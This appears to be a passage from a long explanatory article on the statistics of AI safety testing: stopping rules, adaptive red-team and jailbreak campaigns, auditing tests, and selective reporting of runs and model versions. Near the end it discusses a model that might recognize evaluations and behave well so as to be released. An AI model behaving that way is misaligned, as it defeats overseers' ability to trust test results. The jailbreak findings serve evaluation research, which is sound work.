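where μ is the level of a typical item, σ measures how much the items differ, and zᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution. The prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the prior for σ is exponential with rate 1.

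This prior gives a 95% probability that a typical item's success rate is between 5% and 95%. It gives only about a 0.1% probability to a rate below 1%, a tenth of what a uniform prior gives. This makes the prior pessimistic for a dangerous capability, and overcoming it takes a long run of trials with no successes. Evaluators can change the centre of the prior, and Pilditch suggests setting it to an earlier result when they retest a model. Doing this in a no-regression test of a new model would partly assume the conclusion, because the prior would start from the assumption that the new model resembles the old one.

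To keep the calculation stable, the software also limits the log-odds to between −6 and 6. The estimated rate for any item, or for the whole grouping, therefore can't fall below 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25%. This gives the claim that a harm occurs on fewer than 0.1% of prompts a prior probability of zero, which no amount of clean data can raise. The tool doesn't make rare harms look rarer than they are, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, so an evaluator could miss a tenfold increase in harm. Fable 5.1's failure rate of about 0.5% in Anthropic's consumer app is only twice the lowest rate the software can estimate.

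The prior for a single item changes with the results. After s successes in n tries, let p = s/n and let

γ = 2 × exp(−n/10).

The prior is then Beta(α, β), where α is the larger of γp and 0.5, and β is the larger of γ(1 − p) and 0.5. For 0 successes in 10 tries, γ = 2/e ≈ 0.74. Since γp is zero, α takes its minimum of 0.5, and β is 0.74. Adding the ten unsuccessful tries gives a posterior of

Beta(0.5, 10.74),

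which has a mean of 4.5% and a 97% interval from nearly 0 to 24.6%. Jeffreys' Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior would give the same mean to one decimal place and an interval up to 25.1%.

When the caution for low success rates is active, γ shrinks more slowly, as 2 × exp(−n/50). Pilditch says that this keeps the intervals wider, but it narrows the interval for an item with no successes, because all the extra weight goes to β. The posterior becomes Beta(0.5, 11.64), and the interval now ends at 22.9%. This makes little difference in practice, since the tool then multiplies the width by five.

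### How well it performed

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten tries per item. Optstop ran in shadow mode, which means that each test continued to the end and optstop only recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

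These are good results for ordinary benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about rare harms, because the lowest success rate among the pass/fail settings was about 5% and the caution about rates below 1% never applied. An average difference of 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, can also exceed the rate of a rare harm. The comparison shows only that the shorter test agrees with the longer one, which contains the same early results.

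A separate simulation compared the model's intervals with known true rates, using fixed numbers of items and therefore no optional stopping. For true rates between 10% and 90%, the 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

Most of this gap probably comes from a difference between two averages. The interval describes the average success rate on the items in the test, while Pilditch checked it against the rate in the larger population the items came from. In this simulation, the choice of items added exactly as much variance as chance variation in the ten tries on each item. An interval that allows for only one of these two equal sources should contain the population rate about 82% of the time, close to the observed figure. So a narrow interval from optstop may describe the tested prompts well but understate the uncertainty for new prompts, which are nearly always the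 subject of a safety claim.

When every item had a true rate of exactly 0 or exactly 1, the intervals never contained the true value, and couldn't have, because the cut-offs were at 0.25% and 99.75%. For a model that never behaves harmfully, the error is again on the cautious side.

Pilditch also tested the caution on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the fivefold adjustment, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But Pilditch set the caution to begin below 10% for this experiment, and the default is 1%. If the software compares its own estimate with that limit, 2.7% would not have triggered the caution at the default setting, and the test would still have stopped after 120 trials.

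### Why clean runs stop sooner

A precision rule still favours runs without failures, because their intervals narrow faster. At a steady observed failure rate p, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to √(p(1 − p)/n). In a run without failures, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and each failure widens it again.

The effect is easy to calculate for a simplified version of the rule, with independent prompts, Jeffreys' Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior and a 97% interval. The hierarchical model in optstop would give different numbers.

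| Failures so far | Prompts until the interval is under 5 points | Prompts until it is under 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 295 |
| 1 | about 100 | about 515 |
| 2 | about 130 | about 670 |

Meeting the five-point limit takes about 1,880 prompts for a model that fails half the time. Without the caution, a run with no failures stops after 58 prompts, and a model with a true failure rate of 2% has a 31% chance of producing such a run. An evaluator who then reported "no failures" would mislead readers, although the interval, which extends to 5%, would still be accurate.

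The caution moves the stopping point for a clean run to 295 prompts, and the model with a 2% failure rate gets that far without a failure only 0.3% of the time. It also makes the stopping point jump oddly at an observed failure rate of 1%. A run with two failures in 130 prompts has a rate of 1.5%, so the caution doesn't apply and the test stops there, long before a clean run would. Among runs with an observed rate below 1%, the clean ones still stop first.

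The precision rule is much less dangerous than stopping when the model passes. Suppose the developer wants to claim a failure rate below 1%, and the true rate is exactly 1%. With the caution active, a run with no failures, which happens 5.2% of the time, ends after 295 prompts with an interval whose upper end is just under 1%. If the model fails once, the test continues to about 515 prompts, but the upper end is then slightly above 1%, so the result doesn't support the claim. The developer therefore gets no second chance to pass, unlike under a rule that stops as soon as the posterior probability reaches 95%. This protection disappears if the developer sees the result and decides to run more prompts.

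### Does the stopping rule principle cover optstop?

Pilditch justifies the Bayesian approach by the stopping rule principle, but concedes that the principle strictly applies only to fixed priors. The results set the item-level prior's α and β and are used again in the likelihood, so this prior has the same defect as type II priors. In defence, Pilditch argues that this prior has less influence as the tries accumulate, and that the most important decisions are made at the grouping level, where the prior is fixed.

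The first defence is right about the part of the prior that depends on the data. After 58 tries, γ has fallen to 0.006, and both α and β are at their minimum of 0.5. But Pilditch calls the prior's whole contribution negligible by the time an item stops, which isn't true of a run with no successes. The part that remains is Jeffreys' prior, which puts the upper end of the 97% interval at 5.0% after 58 tries without a success. A uniform prior, another common default, puts it at 6.9%, more than a third higher.

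The second defence is stronger. The grouping model uses the raw counts from every item, not the item-level posteriors. Those posteriors influence when an item stops, but they depend only on results that the grouping model also uses, so the stopping decisions cancel out as usual.

Stopping-rule independence doesn't make the intervals accurate, however. The simulation shows that they can be too narrow even with a fixed sample size. Pilditch acknowledges that the five-point width is a target for precision and doesn't guarantee accuracy.

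The method also needs the items to come in random order. AISI's testing framework, Inspect, can shuffle them but doesn't do so by default. In the setting with the largest saving, optstop would have stopped after 54 of the 200 items. If an evaluator sorted a safety test by type of harm, stopping that early could leave whole categories untested.

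## What can a red-team campaign show when its attacks adapt to earlier results?

Optstop needs its prompts in random order because its calculations treat them as interchangeable. Red-teamers instead choose their next attacks based on which earlier ones came close to working. Pilditch warns that the tool's stopping decisions may be invalid if test items are chosen adaptively or if the model's behaviour changes during the test. Adaptive campaigns can find flaws that a random sample would miss, but their results are much harder to turn into a claim about the model.

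### Why a single failure rate no longer fits

Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts of one kind, which make up 5% of all prompts, and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1%, so an evaluator who sends 500 random prompts expects five failures. A red-teamer instead sends random prompts until the first failure, which takes 100 prompts on average, and then sends 400 more of the kind that worked. This should produce about 81 failures. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the failure rate is Beta(82, 420), and its 95% interval runs from about 13% to just under 20%. The interval contains neither the overall rate of 1% nor the 20% rate for the kind that worked. It estimates the failure rate for the red-teamer's mix of prompts, which depends on when they switched.

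Bayesian analysis can handle adaptive choice if each kind of prompt has its own rate and prior. The choice of the next prompt then depends only on earlier results, so it cancels from the posterior just as the decision to stop does. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies this idea to fixed lists of prompts, choosing at each step which prompt to repeat. On agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out tasks, the method needed 43–44% fewer responses than an equal split between prompts. The method gained little on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model's refusal behaviour was the same on nearly all of them.

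Red-teamers seldom work from a fixed list of attacks, though. They invent new kinds as they go, and the results for those kinds provide little evidence about the ones nobody has thought of.

The results also depend on who is attacking. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models and counted universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. A program put together 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques, of which 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts put together 500 attacks from the same techniques, of which 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Grok's rate was therefore 6% for the program's attacks and 77% for the experts', even though the experts hadn't tailored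 theirs to a particular model.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent an older model 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, with no special technique, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. An earlier study that sent each request once had reported 31%. The two studies differed in other settings too, but extra tries alone can produce a gap this large.

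### Stopping at the first failure, or when time runs out

A campaign that ends at the first failure proves that the model can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". It needs no correction for optional stopping, because one confirmed failure is enough however long the search took. But it doesn't show how often the model fails. A red-teamer who succeeds on attempt 5,000 hasn't shown that the model fails once in 5,000 attempts, since the last attack may work every time.

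The time to the first failure is more informative. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows the mathematics of survival analysis, which medical researchers use for the time until a patient dies or relapses. For each harmful goal, it records the position of the first strategy that worked, or infinity if none worked within the budget. The discovery function

Dis(s) = P(the first success comes at strategy s or earlier)

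then shows how quickly failures appear as the attacker tries more strategies. The area under this curve separates two models that end with the same total number of failures but differ in how much effort it took to find them.

The UK institute reports its own campaigns this way. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Since the experts succeeded against every system, only the time they took can distinguish a well-defended model from a weak one.

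However, the time taken by a single campaign is an imprecise measure of robustness. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, the 95% confidence interval for the average time would run from 1.6 to 237 hours. On the same assumption, the times for two equally robust models would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of cases, so a 40-fold increase between two single campaigns would be barely significant at the 5% level. Times probably vary less when testers learn as they go, which would make the evidence stronger.

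When time runs out before any failure, the campaign gives only a lower limit on the time to failure, which statisticians call a right-censored result. Trajectory Labs got no complete exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours. If the chance of success per hour were constant, the average time to an exploit would be at least 25 hours, at 95% confidence. Treating the 6,500 requests as independent draws would give a far more impressive result, a failure rate below 0.05%. But Kaur argues that the unit of an adaptive campaign is the whole campaign, since each attempt depends on the ones before, so an expert who sends a hundred such attempts has run one trial. At 95% confidence, one trial without an exploit rules out only a success rate above 95% for such campaigns.

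FAR.AI's clean results are easier to interpret because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none in 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a pool puts the share of universal jailbreaks in that pool below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. From this limit, they conclude that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists, but the figure is a lower limit on the average cost. If the share were exactly 0.3%, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding before spending the average amount. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

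The grader can also make a record look cleaner than it is by missing successful attacks. Human experts checked 600 responses and found that FAR.AI's automated grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, too low to count as universal. The experts found no real successes among the Claude and GPT responses they checked, so the grader's miss rate is unknown for the two developers with clean records.

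### Two null hypotheses for an adaptive audit

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, designed a statistical test for campaigns of this kind. They ask whether the model does badly on any sizeable group of inputs, rather than estimating one rate. They score each response 1 if correct and 0 if not. A group is a failure mode if it contains at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and its average score is below a limit. The auditor, who may be a person or a program, picks a group, draws an input from it at random, grades the response, and uses the result to pick the next group.

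The null hypothesis about the model is that no failure mode exists, and the model fails the audit if the auditor rejects it. The null hypothesis about the auditor is that their strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m observations and from then on choose only groups below the limit. If the auditor rejects this second hypothesis, the model passes.

Each null has a running score that starts at 1. In the simplest version for the model's null, the auditor multiplies the score after each response by

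P(response, if accuracy is q − δ) / P(response, if accuracy is q),

where q is the limit and δ is a margin that the auditor chooses beforehand. With a limit of 85% and a margin of 10 points, a correct response multiplies the score by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88, and an incorrect one multiplies it by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67. As with the Bayes factor for an exact null, the average multiplier is 1 if a group's accuracy is exactly 85%, and it is below 1 if the accuracy is higher. Under the model's null, every group the auditor could pick has an accuracy of at least 85%, so the score has no tendency to grow, whichever group comes next and whatever the reason for choosing it. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 5%. Such a score is an e-process, and the auditor can stop at any time without losing the guarantee. Six incorrect responses in a row would be enough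 to reject the model's null.

Zhou and colleagues also tried more elaborate scores. One estimates the alternative accuracy from earlier results instead of fixing it at q − δ. Another spreads the initial stake over many possible starting points, because the simple score shrinks during the first observations, which an auditor usually spends learning where the model is weak.

The two nulls can't both be true, because an auditor can't settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist, but both are false if the model has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy misses. Rejecting the auditor's null is then not a statistical error, so the defective model can pass while the 5% error guarantee still holds. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies the model has no failure mode only if the strategy is certain to find one eventually when one exists, and then only in the limit as the budget grows.

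### Why an audit can't pass a model early

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a model halfway through the budget, even if the red team has found nothing by then. Any test that limits false passes to 5% has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing a model before the m-th observation, which is no better than ignoring the data and passing 5% of models at random.

The proof compares two possible campaigns. In the first, the auditor never settles on a failure mode, so a pass would be correct. In the second, the auditor picks the same groups up to some point before m, then finds a failure mode and stays with it. Up to that point, the results have the same probabilities in both campaigns, so a test that passed the model more than 5% of the time in the first would also do so in the second, where a pass is an error.

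This restriction applies because the red-teamer chooses attacks based on earlier results. When prompts are drawn independently from an unchanging source, early results are evidence about later ones, so a long enough clean run can justify stopping. But earlier results can't rule out that an adaptive red-teamer is about to find a better attack. The restriction doesn't apply to the model's null, so an audit can end in a failure at any time.

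The auditor's score therefore stays at 1 until observation m, when it first changes. With a limit of 85% and an alternative of 95%, each correct response multiplies the score by 0.95/0.85, so it reaches 20 after 27 correct responses in a row. If m is 40, the earliest possible pass is at observation 66. Safety tests usually have much stricter limits. With a failure-rate limit of 1%, even the most favourable alternative, a rate of zero, would require 299 clean responses in a row after the budget had been used up.

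A pass at that point shows only that at least one group from observation m onwards met the limit, because Zhou and colleagues simplify the auditor's null to make the test workable. Their simplified null states that all of those groups are below the limit. An auditor who is still exploring at that stage will pick some good groups, and may pass a model whose failure mode they would have found a few observations later. The size of the budget therefore matters, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger one for high-risk uses. They also suggest setting it to the number of cases a typical user might try. A developer who chose the budget after seeing the results could pick one that produced a pass.

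### What happened in the experiments

Zhou and colleagues first simulated defects using GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They gave the imaginary model an accuracy of at least 85% in biology and physics. Its accuracy in chemistry was lower, from 25–40% for a large defect to 60–77% for a small one. The limit was 85%, the budget m was 40, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. They repeated every setting 100 times.

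An auditor who knew where the defect was could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. The other adaptive auditors had to find the weak questions by training a small neural network on the results so far. They did best with the score that combined a learned alternative with many starting points, and they detected defects far more often than auditors who followed a fixed plan.

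The fixed-plan auditors often passed defective models. For example, if a model's accuracy is 70% in chemistry and 95% in the other two subjects, an auditor who samples the subjects equally sees an average of 86.7%, which is above the limit. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a pass is mathematically correct but readers could mistake it for evidence of a robust model. A developer who wanted a pass would therefore do better to hire a weak red team than to manipulate the statistics.

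When the model had no defect, all the methods passed it at high rates and none reported a false failure mode. This was an easy test of the error guarantee, because chemistry accuracy was 92–96%, well above the limit. The defects were also easy to find in one respect, because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the methods can find a failure mode that covers only 5% of inputs.

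The second experiment tested a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories. The limit was 83%, so the system would have passed a test of its average even though 11 categories fell below the limit. The adaptive auditor didn't know the categories' accuracy, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). In 40 repetitions, the score that had done best on GPQA again detected the problem most often. Only an auditor who knew in advance which categories were weak needed fewer observations.

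Both experiments concern ordinary mistakes, with limits that allow 15–17% of responses to be wrong. Jailbreaks fit the method less well. An attack that one person in a million would write isn't a group containing 5% of inputs, so a model can be vulnerable to it while the model's null is true. The guarantee also requires the auditor to draw inputs at random from the chosen group. If a red-teamer instead writes the most dangerous prompt they can think of, the score could lead the auditor to reject the model's null even though no sizeable group is below the limit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when an auditor generates test cases instead of sampling real ones. The conclusion then applies to the population the generator produces, which may differ from the inputs the system will receive.

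### What a clean record is worth

Even without adaptive attacks, a clean record may be weak evidence of safety. Kaur's run of 520 prompts without a failure favours a failure rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then give the lower one a 56% probability. Favouring the lower rate by 10 to 1 would require 4,602 prompts without a failure.

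The result assumes particular values for the two rates, independent prompts and a perfect grader. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately.

| Assumption | Factor in favour of the lower rate after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|
| Kaur's original comparison, 0.1% against 0.05% | 1.30 |
| The grader misses 23.6% of failures | 1.22 |
| Prompts come in groups of 10 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 | 1.15 |
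| Prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 | 1.08 |
| The rates are 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 |
| The rates are 1% and 0.05% | 143 |

The rows for similar prompts use a standard correction that Kaur describes as approximate. It divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Correlation and grading errors further weaken already weak evidence, but the choice of rates to compare matters far more. The same clean run that barely separates 0.1% from 0.05% is strong evidence against a rate of 1%, so the factor of 1.3 doesn't show that clean benchmarks are worthless.

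A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean run, depending on which rates are compared. One failure in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by 1.5 to 1, which is slightly stronger than the evidence a clean run gives for the lower rate. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure favours the lower rate by 6.8 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average.

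For an adaptive campaign, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the probabilities that the whole campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single clean campaign favours the acceptable model by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. It would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to give the same factor when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the factor is only 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. Kaur chose these probabilities for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a published campaign.

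Measuring them requires a positive control, which means running the same campaign against a model known to have the flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Even ten successes in ten control campaigns are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 74%. If we still assume a 10% success rate against acceptable models, a 74% rate against flawed ones lowers the Bayes factor for one clean campaign from 9 to about 3.5. The factor falls further if the tested model recognizes the evaluation and behaves better than usual, which the control model may not do.

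Kaur thinks the most important open question for these calculations is how well adaptive testing works on very rare harms. With random prompts, ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many clean prompts. An adaptive method that needed a smaller increase would make clean records much more valuable, but Kaur doesn't identify one that has been shown to do so.

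## What if failed runs go unreported or the model is changed between runs?

A red-team campaign that found nothing is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer ran several and reported only that one. The argument for ignoring the stopping rule doesn't cover this case, because some of the results are missing. It also doesn't cover a developer who changes the model between runs.

### Reporting one clean run out of ten

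Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts and a developer wants to report a clean run of 100. A single run is clean with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. A developer who tries up to ten times gets at least one clean run with probability

1 − (1 − 0.133)¹⁰ ≈ 76%.

The reader doesn't have the results of the discarded runs and must use the probability of the report itself. If the reader knows only that the developer found a clean run in up to ten tries, the likelihood of a failure rate θ is

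1 − (1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰)¹⁰.

The term (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰ is the chance that a given run is clean, and the whole expression is the chance that at least one of ten runs is clean. The expression is the same whether the developer stopped at the first clean run or completed all ten. A reader who wrongly assumes the clean run was the only one would use (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰ instead.

The table compares the resulting posteriors, all with a uniform prior. The last row assumes 20 failures across the ten runs, the number expected from a model with a 2% failure rate.

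| What the reader uses | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate is below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The clean run, as if it were the only one | 1.0% | 87% |
| The fact that up to ten tries produced a clean run | 1.7% | 66% |
| All 1,000 results, with 20 failures | 2.1% | 44% |

A single planned run with no failures favours a failure rate of 1% over 2% by 2.8 to 1. If the developer had up to ten tries to get such a run, the factor drops to 1.3. With no limit on the number of tries, any model that sometimes passes will eventually produce a clean run, so reporting one is not evidence for either rate.

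Knowing which try succeeded would help the reader. A clean run on the fifth try slightly favours the 2% rate, and one on the tenth try favours it by about 6 to 1, because the nine earlier runs each contained at least one failure. But readers seldom have this information, given that some developers don't even publish the number of prompts in a single run. A reader who doesn't know the maximum number of tries has to guess it, and the answer depends heavily on the guess. The developer can avoid these problems by publishing the results of every run. If the model hasn't changed, readers can pool the runs into one large test, and how the developer divided them no longer matters.

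### Changing the model until a version passes

Pooling isn't possible when the developer patches the model after each failed test, or tries one training checkpoint (a saved version of the model) after another. Suppose ten versions are all unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes the results are independent, which is roughly true if each version gets new prompts.

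A developer who expects to test up to ten versions can keep the overall error at 5% by setting the error for each test at 0.5%. The developer would then need 528 prompts without a failure, instead of 299, to claim that a version's failure rate is below 1%.

The 40% is the chance that a developer whose versions are all unsafe gets one through, not the chance that a version that passed is unsafe. Suppose one version in ten is safe, safe versions pass 90% of the time, and unsafe ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 versions, 90 safe ones and 45 unsafe ones would pass, so a version that passes has a 67% chance of being safe. If the versions are independent of one another and the one-in-ten figure is right, that chance is the same whether the version that passes is the first or the tenth.

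### The Bayesian reply and its dependence on the prior

The statistician Philip Dawid described this puzzle in 1994. As Senn (2008) summarizes it, Bayesian conclusions about a treatment seem the same whether or not someone picked it for its extreme results. Frequentists expect a correction, because the best of ten results is usually partly due to luck.

Bayesians reply that selection needs no correction if the prior is right and the analyst uses all the data. The choice of the best version depends only on results already in the calculation, so it cancels in the same way as a decision to stop. A good prior also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all fail on about 2% of prompts, and the best of them has no failures in 100 prompts. An analyst who knows roughly how such checkpoints behave might use a Beta(20, 980) prior, which is concentrated around 2%, and would estimate a failure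 rate of 1.8% for the best one. The uniform prior gives 1.0%, because it contains hardly any information to offset the lucky result.

In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), a guest post on a philosophy of statistics blog, Senn explains why the results of the other candidates have no effect. In his example, the analyst gives each of ten treatments a separate prior with fixed settings, so nothing learned about one treatment can change the estimate for another. Senn suggests treating the settings of the prior as unknown too, and giving them a prior of their own. The results for all ten treatments then help to show what a typical treatment is like, which partly restores the correction frequentists expect.

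The same change can make a large difference to a safety claim. Suppose a developer's training process is equally likely to be good, with half of its versions safe, or poor, with only 5% safe. With the pass rates given above, a first version that passes is 87% likely to be safe. If nine versions fail before the tenth passes, the probability falls to 50%, because nine failures make it more likely that the process is poor. An analyst who instead gave every version an independent 27.5% chance of being safe, the average for the two processes, would calculate 87% in both cases.

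Senn calls this dependence on the prior "disturbing", but he doesn't conclude that the frequentists are right, and he thinks it is useful to consider both approaches. The example shows that the Bayesian reply is hard to apply to safety tests, because the developer has to disclose the failed versions and the analyst needs a prior that connects them to the one that passed. A default prior applied to each version separately doesn't connect them.

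### Fresh prompts and reused prompts

Corrections for the number of versions also fail if the developer patches the model and retests it on the same prompts. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 500 prompts, and the developer trains it to handle exactly those ten without changing anything else. The rerun has no failures. An analyst who treated it as new data would conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.6%. On fresh prompts the model would still fail about 2% of the time, and its chance of passing 500 in a row would be about 1 in 24,000.

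Old prompts are still useful for checking a patch, since a repeated failure shows that it didn't work. But passing an old prompt is weak evidence that the model will pass new ones.

Reusing test prompts causes problems even when nobody trains the model on them. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score on a fixed set of prompts is partly picking the one that happens to suit those prompts. The usual protection is a held-out test, which uses prompts that played no part in training or in choosing between versions. Strictly speaking, it works only once. If the model fails and the developer changes it in response, the result has influenced the next version, and the prompts are no longer held out.

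Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that repeated use can quickly make held-out data unreliable. In one experiment they generated data with random labels, so no rule could predict them with more than 50% accuracy. They then selected variables that seemed related to the labels in both the training data and the held-out data. A rule built from 500 of these variables appeared to be about 63% accurate on the held-out data, but it was no better than chance on new data.

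Their remedy was to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the training score with the held-out one. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with some random noise, and it gives only a fixed number of such answers. This method allows many more questions than a single-use test. It is less suitable for rare harms, because noise of even one percentage point would hide a failure rate of 0.5%. A developer who can write or generate more prompts will usually do better to test each version on fresh ones.

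### What software engineers do after a fix

Engineers who test safety-critical software faced the same question long before AI developers did. In the nuclear case that Littlewood and Wright studied, if the shutdown system failed even once during its test, the engineers had to find and remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as a new system and repeat the test. This sounds strict because the software gets no credit for its earlier successes.

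Littlewood and Wright point out that restarting the test after a failure can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure. A system that took the test often enough would eventually pass, even if nobody fixed anything. One that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 passes about 1% of the time, so it would need about 100 attempts on average.

They propose keeping all the earlier results and calculating how many more clean demands the system needs. The first test still requires 4,602 clean demands, but the length of the second depends on when the system failed during the first.

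| First failure | Further clean demands required |
|---|---|
| Demand 1 | 6,634 |
| Demand 1,000 | 5,635 |
| Demand 2,033 | 4,602 |
| Demand 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure therefore makes the next test longer than the first, and a late failure makes it shorter. Littlewood and Wright dislike the second effect, which disappears under the requirement they prefer, one based on predicted future performance. If the operator has to be about 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed, the first test is the same length as before, but a failure on its last demand leads to a second test of 4,627 demands. Under this rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the first.

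The first calculation, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate, also works for an AI model. With the 1% limit and 95% posterior probability used earlier, one failure raises the number of prompts needed from 298 to 472. If the model fails at prompt 50 and the developer patches it, the new version must pass 422 more prompts without a failure.

The method gives no credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that a single fault may contribute very little to the total failure rate, so removing it may hardly help. But they admit that their model leaves out the possibility that a repair introduces a new and worse fault, which they thought would be difficult to include. This omission matters more for AI models, because further training can alter a model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the original failure. Results from the old version are then a doubtful guide to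 the new one, and the safest course is to require a full test on fresh prompts and to publish the earlier failures along with it.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI evaluation comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models on general quality rather than safety. Visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they chose. By their count, between January and March 2025 Meta tested 27 private variants, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the site's ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43.

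To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The team discloses that several of its members work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

They also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal, argues that the simulation was wrong altogether because it drew scores from a bell curve instead of simulating votes, and the width of the curve determined the result. In the rebuttal's simulation, 50 identical variants had nearly the same scores.

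The scores of the two identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points in each direction. Roughly calculated from that margin, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average through luck alone. That is enough to gain several places but much less than 100 points, and the error shrinks as votes accumulate. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would therefore have to come mostly from real differences between them. Choosing a better variant is ordinary product development, and only the part of the score that comes from luck is misleading.

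Arena, the company behind the leaderboard, replied that this bias "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote on the released model. That is correct if there are enough new votes to outweigh the old ones, for the same reason that fresh prompts are better than reused ones. Arena used to count votes from private testing towards the 2,000 that a model needed to be listed. It now marks a score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer tested more than ten variants at once. The best score among ten identical variants would still be about 16 points too high at the same margin of error.

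Arena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that if companies can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, the site encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful information about how well they are doing. New votes can correct the winner's score without revealing how many variants lost.

### The argument over Claude 4

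In 2025 the writer nostalgebraist made a similar charge about the safety assessment in Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models. The card described running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide further training. Nostalgebraist read this as an implicit stopping rule, "we'll keep on doing this until enough of our eval suite passes". Any model released under such a rule will pass most of the tests, so the passes are poor evidence that it is safe.

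Nostalgebraist worried that two kinds of model could pass the tests. One has learned to behave well in the tested situations but not in similar ones. The other is deceptive, recognizes the tests, and behaves well so that it will be released. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was deceptive in this way, but said that little of that doubt came from evidence in the system card. The released snapshot might also be a "lucky roll" that passed these tests by chance and would often fail others like them. One suggested remedy was to consult some evaluations much less often, ideally only once at the end. But Nostalgebraist noted that a developer whose model fails the final test will presumably try to fix the model, and so use the test as a guide after all.

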